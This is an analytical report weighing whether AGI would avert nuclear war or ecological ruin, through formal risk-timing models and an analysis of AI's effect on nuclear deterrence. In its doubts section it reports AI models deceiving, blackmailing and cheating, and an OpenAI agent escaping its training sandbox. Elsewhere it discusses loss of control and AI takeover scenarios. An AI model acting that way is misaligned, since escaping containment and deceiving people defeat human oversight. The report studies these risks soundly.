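# Would artificial general intelligence prevent nuclear or ecological catastrophe? The arguments and evidence on each side

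## The hope, the doubt and the dangers in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Some of the people trying to build such systems, and some philosophers, hope the systems will save humanity from dangers it has created, above all nuclear war and the ruin of the natural world. Many people doubt this, often because they think neither danger comes from a lack of intelligence. Others expect capable AI to make both dangers worse.

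### What AGI means, and what AI can do in late 2026

People who build AI define AGI differently. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Time that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities people have (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). His test is whether a machine could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. That is well past the usual definition of AGI and close to superintelligence. The difference matters for any claim about peace or climate, because a machine as good as a competent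 diplomat might achieve much less than one better than every diplomat who ever lived.

Today's leading systems are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, answer questions and act on written instructions. They write much of the code at Anthropic and do research mathematics. In November 2026 an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpoge, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote that he had guided Claude through it. Many people considered this the hardest open problem in mathematics (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Hassabis had said a year and a half earlier that such a result would not settle the question for him, because a scientist must also find conjectures worth proving.

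Skill at mathematics says little about what a system will do with its skill. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and most versions of the hope assume that it succeeds. (It would not be enough. An AI system that faithfully helps a general win a war is aligned with the general.)

### Two dangers of human making

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each relies on deterrence, which means convincing its enemies that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. The threat works only if a state could still retaliate after being hit first, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. A government that doubts it could strike back has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons.

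A leader who wants to respond to a nuclear attack before the warheads land has only minutes to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from one continent to another, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take much less. Some of that time is spent detecting the launch and checking the signal. A faulty sensor or computer can produce a false alarm in those same minutes, so a nuclear war could begin without anyone having wanted it. Smoke from burning cities could then dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter.

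Ecological damage builds up through billions of ordinary decisions rather than a single urgent one, and the people who gain from each decision are often not the people it harms. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, where much of it stays for centuries, so the warming at any date depends mainly on total human emissions up to that date. Warming combines with farming, logging, overfishing and pollution to drive species to extinction, and it can damage a coral reef or a rainforest too badly for it to recover.

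People created both dangers. They built the warheads and burn the fuel, and they could in principle stop. That is why some see AI as the help they have been missing, while others think it addresses the wrong problem.

Nuclear war and ecological collapse could each be catastrophic without killing everyone. A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and perhaps billions through famine, but still leave survivors who might rebuild. Severe warming could wreck harvests and empty whole regions without threatening the survival of the species. Some of the disasters people fear from AI would leave no survivors, so an AI takeover and a nuclear war are not equally serious risks even if they are equally likely.

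### The hope and its four routes

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that aligned superintelligence could advise people on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, counter new bioweapons and "help coordinate efforts to avoid war". He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates, so refusing surgery is not safe either. Bostrom argues that a world that gives up superintelligence likewise stays exposed to its existing dangers, which he thinks will grow as other powerful technologies arrive. However, the main benefit in his model of how long to wait for safer AI is the prospect of curing disease and ageing. He mentions avoiding war only in passing, so anyone who cites him for the view that AGI would prevent nuclear war is relying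 on a small part of his argument.

Hassabis has been more definite about climate. He sees more technology as the only way to solve it because, he told Perrigo, "I don't think we're going to get collective action together quick enough". He has in mind fusion, better batteries and new superconductors, and he compares AI to the cavalry. He also argues that if energy became clean and almost free, desalination could end water shortages, which would remove a major source of conflict. He concedes that it is not the only source and that people would probably still want power. In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) reports, Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else".

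Other companies make promises of the same kind in more general terms. The company that makes ChatGPT, in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, predicted in November 2025 that AI would speed up materials science and climate modelling. Amodei has listed global peace among the things to which powerful AI could contribute. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expects superintelligence to improve people's "freedom and safety". What stands out in these statements is how much more they offer on climate than on war. For climate their authors can name devices and fields of research. For war they mostly name the result they would like. (They also sell the technology, which is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere, though it does not make them wrong.)

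The hope takes four routes, and each needs different things to go right.

One way artificial general intelligence could help prevent catastrophe is by improving warning and judgement. AI systems might distinguish a real missile launch from a sensor fault, or show a leader where a planned escalation is likely to end. They might also predict regional climate more precisely and detect a failing fishery or forest early enough for people to act. This approach leaves people in charge, but it requires them to listen to the systems' advice and recognise when it is wrong.

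The route Hassabis describes is new technology, which is attractive largely because it may need no treaty. A buyer who cares nothing about the climate will still choose clean power if it is cheaper. It is hard to think of an invention that would do the same for nuclear weapons. The nearest candidate is probably a missile shield, but a reliable one would take away the other side's second-strike capability, which deterrence depends on.

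Bostrom's remark about coordinating to avoid war suggests that AI could make it easier for governments to agree. Governments often fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them, because they misread one another or cannot check whether the other side is cheating. An AI mediator might find terms that human negotiators overlook, and AI analysis of satellite images might make cheating harder to hide.

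The last and most drastic route is to impose safety through overwhelming power. Amodei argues that a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies could defend itself against autocracies and contain them if it dominated powerful AI. He is more concerned with totalitarian rule than with nuclear war, but the same reasoning applies to war, since a power that nobody could resist could also forbid others to fight. In a more radical version, AI systems would take over much of government, on the theory that a machine has no nation of its own to favour, although whoever chooses its goals probably has one.

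### The doubts

The most common doubt is that the obstacle is a lack of agreement, not a lack of knowledge. In *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems*, the commentator Johnstone (2026) argues that humanity has long been able to stop waging wars and destroying the biosphere, but the people with power and money prevent it. She says smarter machines in their hands would only bring them more money and control. Her argument works just as well if the people standing in the way are frightened generals or voters who dislike fuel taxes.

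Hassabis, like Johnstone, thinks that collective action on climate is failing. They disagree only over whether technology can get around that failure. It may do so for electricity, but it is much harder to see how it could for warheads, which governments keep because other governments have them. When asked what keeps him up at night, Hassabis named international standards and cooperation over AI. This points to a difficulty in his position, because the technology that he hopes will make up for the lack of collective action needs a good deal of collective action to arrive safely.

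Another doubt is that the same abilities also help attackers and polluters. An AI system that finds new battery materials can also find new oil, and a tool for verifying a treaty can pick targets. Amodei is "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold against a state with powerful AI. He suggests that such a state might locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or launch a cyberattack on the satellites that detect launches. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments bring AI models into the decision chain or if the models gain unauthorized access. These judgements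 do not really conflict, because safeguards against an AI system setting off a launch do little to stop a government from using AI to make its enemy's arsenal useless.

The race to build AGI may be dangerous in itself, because a developer or country that slows down for safety can fall behind. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on 30 November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want the leading developers to accept shared limits so that the cautious ones do not lose ground, and they say a pause in OpenAI's own training in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not propose a first limit or name anyone to check compliance. Governments are no closer to an agreement. In September the heads of OpenAI and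 Anthropic appealed at the United Nations for global cooperation, but President Trump rejected the appeal, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

AI systems may also be unreliable or misaligned. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours researchers have already seen in AI models, and OpenAI's September pause came after one of its agents escaped the closed environment where the company was training it. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. A United Nations scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI systems could do catastrophic damage, whether they act by themselves or people misuse them, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. One essayist for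 Imagining the Digital Future (2026) pictures AI systems outside anyone's control causing pollution and war on an unprecedented scale, the opposite of what is hoped for. Experts disagree about the danger. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are science fiction and help the companies recruit. Hassabis thinks nobody yet knows enough to put a number on the risk.

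Even if the benefits are real, harm may come before them. A new reactor takes years to build once designed, while a new cyberweapon is ready as soon as the code works. Hassabis himself expects a turbulent transition, lasting about a decade according to Lichtenberg (2026), before what he calls "radical abundance". Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, thinks AI has already "supercharged" the nuclear threat. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), she says AI is changing the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they interact. If she is right, the years before AGI could be the most dangerous, and AGI could arrive too late to prevent a nuclear war.

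### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest is that AGI could supply the means to avert a nuclear or ecological catastrophe. A stronger claim is that governments, companies and ordinary people would use it that way. The strongest is that total risk would fall, even counting the danger from AI itself. Johnstone does not dispute the first claim, since she thinks the means have existed for generations, but she argues against the second. Wang's warning concerns only the third. Bostrom's sentence about war directly supports only the first, because he writes "could".

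Whether AGI could supply the means to prevent a catastrophe is partly an engineering question. Climate projections and field trials show how much an AI tool might save if people adopted it, and controlled experiments can test whether AI advice improves human judgement or helps opponents reach agreement. Whether people would use those means is a question about behaviour. History shows what led governments to limit weapons and pollution before, military incidents show how officers treat a machine's output under pressure, and measured energy use shows whether the AI industry has so far raised or cut emissions. Experiments in which language models play national leaders in a crisis bear on both questions, though simulated wars have no real consequences for the participants.

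The claim about total risk is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the world both with and without AGI. Formal models make the trade-off explicit, but their results depend on the probabilities assumed. Strategic analysis can trace how AI would change the incentive to strike first. Forecasts and opinion polls record what people expect, which is weaker evidence about what will happen. The total risk also depends on whose losses count. Bostrom distinguishes a view that considers only people now alive from one that includes all future generations, under which extinction weighs far more heavily.

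The answers may also differ between the two dangers. Cheap clean energy could do a great deal for the climate without reducing nuclear arsenals.

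## Formal models of whether building AGI lowers total risk

Economists and philosophers have used small formal models, often a few lines of algebra, to compare a world that builds AGI with one that builds it later or never. Most of these models compare the danger that accumulates while humanity waits with the danger of building AGI.

The names for these dangers go back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains. A state risk comes from being in a hazardous condition, and it accumulates with each year spent there. Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk, and so is living on a planet that asteroids sometimes hit. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and humanity runs it once. (Climate change usually goes down as a state risk, though it fits badly, because the danger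 in any year depends on all the emissions before it.)

Delaying AGI by a year adds a year of exposure to nuclear war, but it also gives researchers another year to make AGI safer. Whether to wait depends on which effect is larger.

### How long to wait

Bostrom credits the simplest model of this trade-off to Binder, who published it in 2021. In the model, d is the background hazard, the yearly probability of catastrophe from all causes other than building AGI, and p is the probability that AGI would destroy humanity if someone built it today. Safety research reduces p at a constant proportional rate, s. If the launch goes well, AGI permanently eliminates d. The only aim is to end up safe.

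Suppose humanity builds AGI after t years. It has to survive the wait, which has a probability of e^(−dt), and then survive the launch, which has a probability of 1 − p. The chance of doing both is

e^(−dt) × (1 − p)

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at a rate of d a year. It also raises the second factor, because p is falling, and the proportional gain is sp/(1 − p) a year. Waiting helps for as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The best launch date is the moment when they are equal:

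p/(1 − p) = d/s

The left side is the odds that launching AGI ends in disaster. The right side compares how fast the world's other dangers accumulate with how fast AGI is getting safer.

Suppose p starts at 10% and s is 10% a year. If the background hazard is 0.2% a year, the right side is 0.02, so the best moment comes after about 16 years, when p has fallen to just under 2%. If the background hazard is 1% a year, p only has to fall to about 9%, which takes about one year.

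All this assumes that a successful AGI ends every other danger. Most of the hopes for AGI are more modest than that, so it is worth asking what happens if AGI leaves some yearly hazard, d′, in place. The extension that follows is new here and is not Binder's. A hazard that never goes away catches up with humanity eventually, so the aim can no longer be to survive for ever. Let it be to survive until some distant date T. The chance of success becomes

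e^(−dt) × (1 − p) × e^(−d′(T − t))

Each year of waiting now replaces a year at hazard d′ with a year at hazard d. It therefore adds a risk of d − d′ rather than d, and the best launch date is when p/(1 − p) = (d − d′)/s. If AGI would remove only half of a 0.2% hazard, p has to fall to 1% before launch, which takes about 23 years instead of 16. The table keeps s at 10% a year and varies the hazard that AGI removes.

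| Yearly hazard AGI removes (d − d′) | Risk at the best launch date | Wait if p starts at 10% | Wait if p starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1 year | 17 years |
| 0.2% | 2% | 16 years | 32 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 23 years | 39 years |
| 0.002% | 0.02% | 62 years | 78 years |
| Nothing | None is low enough | No end | No end |

If AGI removes none of the danger, or adds to it so that d′ is larger than d, this argument for building it fails, although there may be others, such as medicine. Solving alignment lowers p but does not determine d′, which could be larger than d even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted. For instance, the owners could be rival states that want to find each other's submarines.

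People who expect AGI to protect humanity often set d′ at zero without arguing for that value. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* sets it at zero by defining an aligned superintelligence as one that poses no threat itself and is powerful enough to eliminate every other threat. But someone would still have to use that power, and nuclear-armed governments would have to allow it.

The same essay nevertheless argues that nuclear war and climate change are poor reasons to hurry. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent ruin). The combined risk is roughly 0.002% a year, which corresponds to the table row with a wait of 62 years or more. The essay's guess is that a year of alignment research would cut the risk from AI by a full percentage point, hundreds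 of times as much as a year's delay would add through war and warming. It argues that technologies that do not exist yet, such as engineered pathogens that almost anyone could make, are a better reason to hurry.

Ord's figures are so low partly because they leave out any disaster from which humanity would recover. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not count. Someone who thinks such a war is a tenth as bad as extinction should treat a 1% yearly chance of it roughly like a 0.1% chance of extinction, which brings the wait back to 23 years. A government that considers its own destruction as bad as extinction would use the full 1%. It would then launch AGI at a risk of 9%, even though the best time for humanity as a whole might be when the risk is 1% or 2%.

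### What longer lives do to the answer

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies the same kind of balance to a different goal, the expected remaining years of life of people who are already alive. The harm of waiting therefore includes deaths from all causes, mostly disease and old age.

His simplest case compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he supposes, people have 40 more years to live on average, which corresponds to a yearly death rate, m0, of 1/40 or 2.5%. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. The death rate, m1, falls to about 1/1,400, and so people live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever

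x < 1 − m1/m0

With these numbers the threshold is 97%. A launch nearly certain to kill everyone could still raise people's expected years of life, because the small chance that everyone survives would bring each of them so many extra years. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the threshold falls to 33%.

Preventing war contributes almost nothing to the 97% threshold. If AGI did nothing about disease or ageing but removed a catastrophe hazard of 0.2 percentage points, the yearly death rate would fall from 2.5% to 2.3%. Life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 43 and a half, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 2.3/2.5, or 8%. (This variation is not in Bostrom's paper.)

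The promise of very long life affects timing just as much. In Bostrom's model, if safety improves with time, the best time to launch is when the risk p falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s). If safety improves at a rate s of 10% a year and AGI brings very long life, that threshold is about 19%, so a world that starts at a 10% risk should launch at once. If AGI removes only the 0.2-point hazard, the threshold is 1.6%, and the same world should wait about 18 years.

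In more elaborate versions of the model, Bostrom discounts future years. A 3% discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 16% in this example. He also expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can work with the real system, then slow as they solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly, then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely.

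He also considers what happens if AI makes the world more dangerous just before AGI is ready, for example by spreading bioweapons or by raising the stakes between great powers until they go to war. In his model that shortens the best pause, because people have more reason to leave a dangerous period quickly. Harm from early AI therefore strengthens the case for finishing AGI, but only if AGI would undo that harm, which is again a question about d′.

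In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He complains that Bostrom counts only people now alive, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers care about the far future. He also thinks Bostrom substitutes a calculation about well-being for what people want. Haggstrom expects that an ordinary person would reject even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He says that nobody should gamble with everyone's life without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom never mentions consent.

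If future people count equally, as the objection holds, only extinction threatens most of what matters, because other people will be born after those who die of old age. The relevant hazard then falls from 2.5% a year to something like Binder's d, and the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19% to 2% or less. Haggstrom's claim about ordinary people is only his guess, but he is surely right that expected years of life leave out much of what people care about.

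Bostrom concedes much of this in advance. He leaves future generations for later work and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Nobody can simply choose the date of superintelligence, and he lists many ways in which an attempt to delay it could go wrong. A pause might push the work into secret military programmes, let computing hardware accumulate so that progress resumes with a jump, or become a permanent ban. Haggstrom regards the restriction to living people as a form of deniability. That seems harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction in the paper's subtitle.

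### Does faster progress make the world safer?

Economists have asked the broader question of whether technological progress in general makes civilisation more or less likely to survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a yearly hazard that depends only on the level of technology, which determines both the weapons people can make and the protections they have against them. Civilisation passes through each level once, and the total hazard it faces there is the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years it stays. If it moves through twice as fast, it faces half the total hazard.

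If humanity is on the way to safety, speeding up gets it there with less accumulated risk. If it is not, catastrophe will come sooner or later, and speeding up temporarily cannot make it more certain. Stopping forever is the worst choice, because a risk that never falls eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would eventually end in catastrophe.

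This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one against a short pause. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, catastrophe becomes more likely than not only after almost 700 years, while a ten-year pause adds about 1% to the risk.

The result also depends on everything speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks only with the passage of time. If technology grows slightly slower than linearly, the total hazard over time is finite. If it grows slightly faster, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Treaties and trust between governments may well depend on the passage of time in this way. An AI system that shortened weapons research from ten years to one without shortening arms negotiations would create the situation the counterexample describes.

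*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a similar case in biology. Suppose a philanthropist speeds up academic science, so people become able to engineer deadly viruses sooner. If the best defences will come from AI, which is advancing independently, the philanthropist has lengthened the period in which attackers have the advantage.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that the danger can eventually fall even if technology does not become safer by itself. They assume that every advance makes the world more dangerous, but that a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. A poor society spends little on safety because it needs the goods. A richer society gives up more consumption for safety because additional consumption matters less and it has a more valuable future to lose. The danger therefore rises at first and later falls.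 They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve on which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it cuts the value by half or less, catastrophe comes eventually, even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence favours the first case. They simulate a world with 2% growth and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. In their simulation, the hazard begins to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. A sudden leap forward of ten years adds about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

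That simulation can be used to estimate roughly how much risk AGI would justify by making the world safer. The calculation is this report's own, and it assumes that the simulation's hazard covers every danger except AGI. If AGI only moved the world ten years ahead, it would justify a one-off risk of about 1%. If it ended every other danger at once, it would justify a risk of up to 35%, because the chance of survival without it is 65%. The 35% figure is far below 97%, and it compares building AGI only with never building it. Waiting for a safer version could be better than either.

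Risk may also come from the act of making a discovery, as when a laboratory creates a new virus or a company switches on a new kind of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speed makes no difference to this "step risk" if each discovery carries a fixed danger, because humanity will make the same discoveries either way. Speed does harm if discoveries are more dangerous when they come close together, unless governments respond with enough extra caution. If all risk is step risk, the safest course is to stop making discoveries altogether.

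In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two kinds of risk and conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may well be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, goes too far in taking this to mean that people outrun risk rather than eliminate it by waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth brings safety in their model. They also warn that bad enough policy could overturn the result, and cite Shulman and Thornley's finding that real policy on existential risk is far from the best available.

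A simpler reason not to use their result as an argument for AGI is that the result is about speeding up all technology, while AGI is a single technology with an unusually large step risk. Someone can want faster progress in vaccines, batteries and solar panels while wanting AGI to come later.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones models AI more directly. In his 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, reports that in this model even infinite wealth might not justify the risk.

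A simpler, one-off version of the choice in Jones's model helps show why. Suppose a year of life is worth four times what a person consumes in a year, about the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. Suppose also that each doubling of consumption cuts the value of one more unit to a quarter. A society would then accept an extinction risk of up to 18% to become ten times richer. It would accept only 20% for infinite riches, because people already have most of what consumption can give them. If each doubling only halves the value of one more unit, the society would accept a risk of up to 37% to become ten times richer, and any risk short of certain extinction for infinite riches.

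The same ceiling does not apply to longer life. On either assumption, a society that counted each year equally, and only its living members, would accept a risk of up to 50% to double everyone's remaining years, even with no extra wealth. Jones likewise finds that people would tolerate much more risk from an AI that also reduced mortality. So in both his model and Bostrom's, medical progress is what justifies large gambles.

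Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They compare a future in which AI serves human welfare with several in which it takes over and does not. In their model, a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all, unless the benefits of consumption had no upper limit. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

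Growiec and Prettner include futures in which extinction comes some time after AGI is launched, either because a danger builds up unnoticed or because a misaligned AI turns against people only after it gains a new capability. For ecological catastrophe, the worrying case is a danger that grows with the economy. Growiec and Prettner expect a fully automated economy to grow at 20% to 30% a year, about as fast as computing power. If the hazard rose in proportion to output, annual growth of 25% would raise it from 0.1% to 1% a year in about ten years. At 3% growth, that would take nearly eighty years. Clean technology could stop damage from rising with output, but only if it improved as fast as the economy grew. Otherwise, d′ would end up above d even if AGI arrived safely and made everyone rich.

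### Will the dangerous period end?

Most of these models depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is in a short period of high risk that will be followed by lasting safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace the idea to Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord. They also report the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it may seem naive to expect the next technologies to make it safer.

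Reducing risk today brings the enormous benefits people hope for only if the risk then stays low. If the hazard stays at 0.2% a year forever, humanity can expect to last another 500 years. If some great effort removed all danger for the next century and the hazard then returned, the expectation would rise to 600 years. With a hazard of 1% a year, the same effort would raise it from 100 years to 200. In both cases, a century of perfect safety adds only one century to humanity's expected future.

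The claim that AGI would make the world permanently safer is a version of the time-of-perils hypothesis, so it needs the same defence. Optimists could answer Thorstad that because superintelligence would be unlike any earlier technology, history is a poor guide to its effects. That may be true, but then they could not use history to support their own claim either.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about wealth is the best reply, because it explains how the danger could fall even if technology doesn't become safer. It holds even if the planner cares little about the distant future. There is some evidence that people do spend more on safety as they get richer. Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of both spending and research, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

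Those examples mostly concern dangers that a country can reduce for its own citizens, unlike nuclear weapons. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft in 2019, one participant objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". A richer government may buy more warheads because it values its citizens' lives more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model omits this motive, since its planner has no enemies. The reply to Thorstad is therefore fairly convincing for domestic pollution, less so for the climate, where each country gains from leaving others to cut emissions, and weak for nuclear war.

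### Working with guesses

Nobody knows d, d′ or p, and expert estimates of them can differ by orders of magnitude. Clancy shows how such a disagreement can change a model's conclusion. He used forecasts of biological catastrophe from a tournament of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. He estimates that the experts put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. With the experts' figures, one version of his model implies that speeding up science is a mistake if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. The superforecasters' figures lead to that conclusion only if the distant future is given an extremely high value.

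The rate of safety progress, s, is no better known. Bostrom points out that both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch, and Binder's formula gives the same pattern. With the same 10% risk from AGI and background hazard of 0.2%, if s is 1% a year, waiting reduces the AGI risk too slowly to be worthwhile, so the best launch date is today. If s is 10% a year, the best wait is 16 years.

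Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a much faster rate. He models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, stronger AI and safety research. In his scenario, putting all of it into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. Inserted loosely into Binder's formula, that rate gives a wait of less than two years and a final risk below 0.1%. Gan fitted the rate to other people's judgements, and he says that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. The three rates imply launching now, in 16 years and in two years respectively, and only the last two lead to a low final risk.

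Gan also finds state risk in AI development. The longer a powerful but imperfect model stays in use, the more chances it has to do harm, even if developers pause work on stronger models. A pause therefore leaves people exposed to risk from existing AI as well as from nuclear weapons.

Even with guessed inputs, the models can be used to estimate how much a mistake about the background hazard lowers the chance of survival. In Binder's version, with p starting at 10% and s at 10%, people who believe the hazard is 1% when it is really 0.2% launch after one year instead of 16, and their chance of ending up safe is about 91% instead of 95%. If they believe it is 0.2% when it is really 1%, they wait 16 years instead of one, and their chance is 83% instead of 90%. (These figures too were calculated for this report.) With these inputs, neither launching early nor waiting is always the safer choice,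 and knowing the background hazard more accurately would raise the chance of survival by several percentage points.

When the inputs are this uncertain, a rule that responds to evidence is better than a date fixed in advance. In one of Bostrom's versions, developers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, launching early if it keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who does not know how dangerous a technology is or what its developers have learned about it. The paper proves that a cap on how fast the technology may grow, revised as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee.

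Both results assume that someone can decide when to launch AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models competing companies, each of which divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Knowing the best launch date is then of little practical use, because each company launches when it fears that another is about to.

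d′ has received the least attention of all the inputs. Binder's model sets it to zero, and Bostrom's includes it in a death rate that depends mainly on medicine. Yet in the extended formula, d′ determines whether protection from other dangers is a reason to build AGI at all. For nuclear war, its value depends on whether AI would make it easier to find submarines, intercept missiles or recognise a false alarm, and on what frightened governments would do as a result.

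## How advanced AI could steady or upset nuclear deterrence

Whether AGI would make nuclear war less likely depends largely on its effect on strategic stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines strategic stability as a situation in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. An AI tool can reduce one of these incentives while increasing the other.

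Nobody has fought a nuclear war with advanced AI, so nearly all the evidence consists of specialists' arguments. AI plays only a small part in nuclear operations so far. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the matter was "clearly taking a back seat" to other concerns at the Pentagon.

### Warning, time and communication

An AI system could prevent a nuclear war by identifying a false alarm. American early warning combines infrared and radar data, and computers already do much of this work. Austin Long, a former strategist for the US Joint Staff, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could also compare a signal with past launches and with intelligence about the enemy's readiness. If the radar shows hundreds of missiles while the enemy's submarines are in port, the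 radar reading is probably wrong. Long thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is modest compared with the risk from today's partly automated system.

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a 1979 incident in which someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. An AI system that saw only sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data that an attack would produce. Long's version, which also uses other sources, might have done better if those sources were independent of the faulty one. Su and colleagues add that there have been very few nuclear crises for an AI system to learn from. They also point out that governments fear both missing a real attack and detecting a false one, and that a system tuned to avoid missing attacks will usually raise more false alarms.

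Faster analysis could leave leaders more of the half hour to think. But participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 warned that militaries might use the time saved to act sooner instead. One participant considered delay itself useful, because diplomacy through human channels slows a crisis down. Also, if AI saves an American president four minutes, a rival may conclude that the United States can now launch four minutes earlier.

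The case for better communications is stronger. Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect attacks and to order or withhold nuclear use. AI could help it survive a first strike by finding new routes for orders when the usual ones are cut. A leader who trusts that orders will get through after an attack has less need to send them before it. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, considers both this use and AI tools that support decisions relatively low-risk and probably stabilising.

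AI could also help verify treaties, though there is less to verify now that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, has expired. It lapsed in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Software that counts mobile launchers to verify a treaty could also help an attacker find them.

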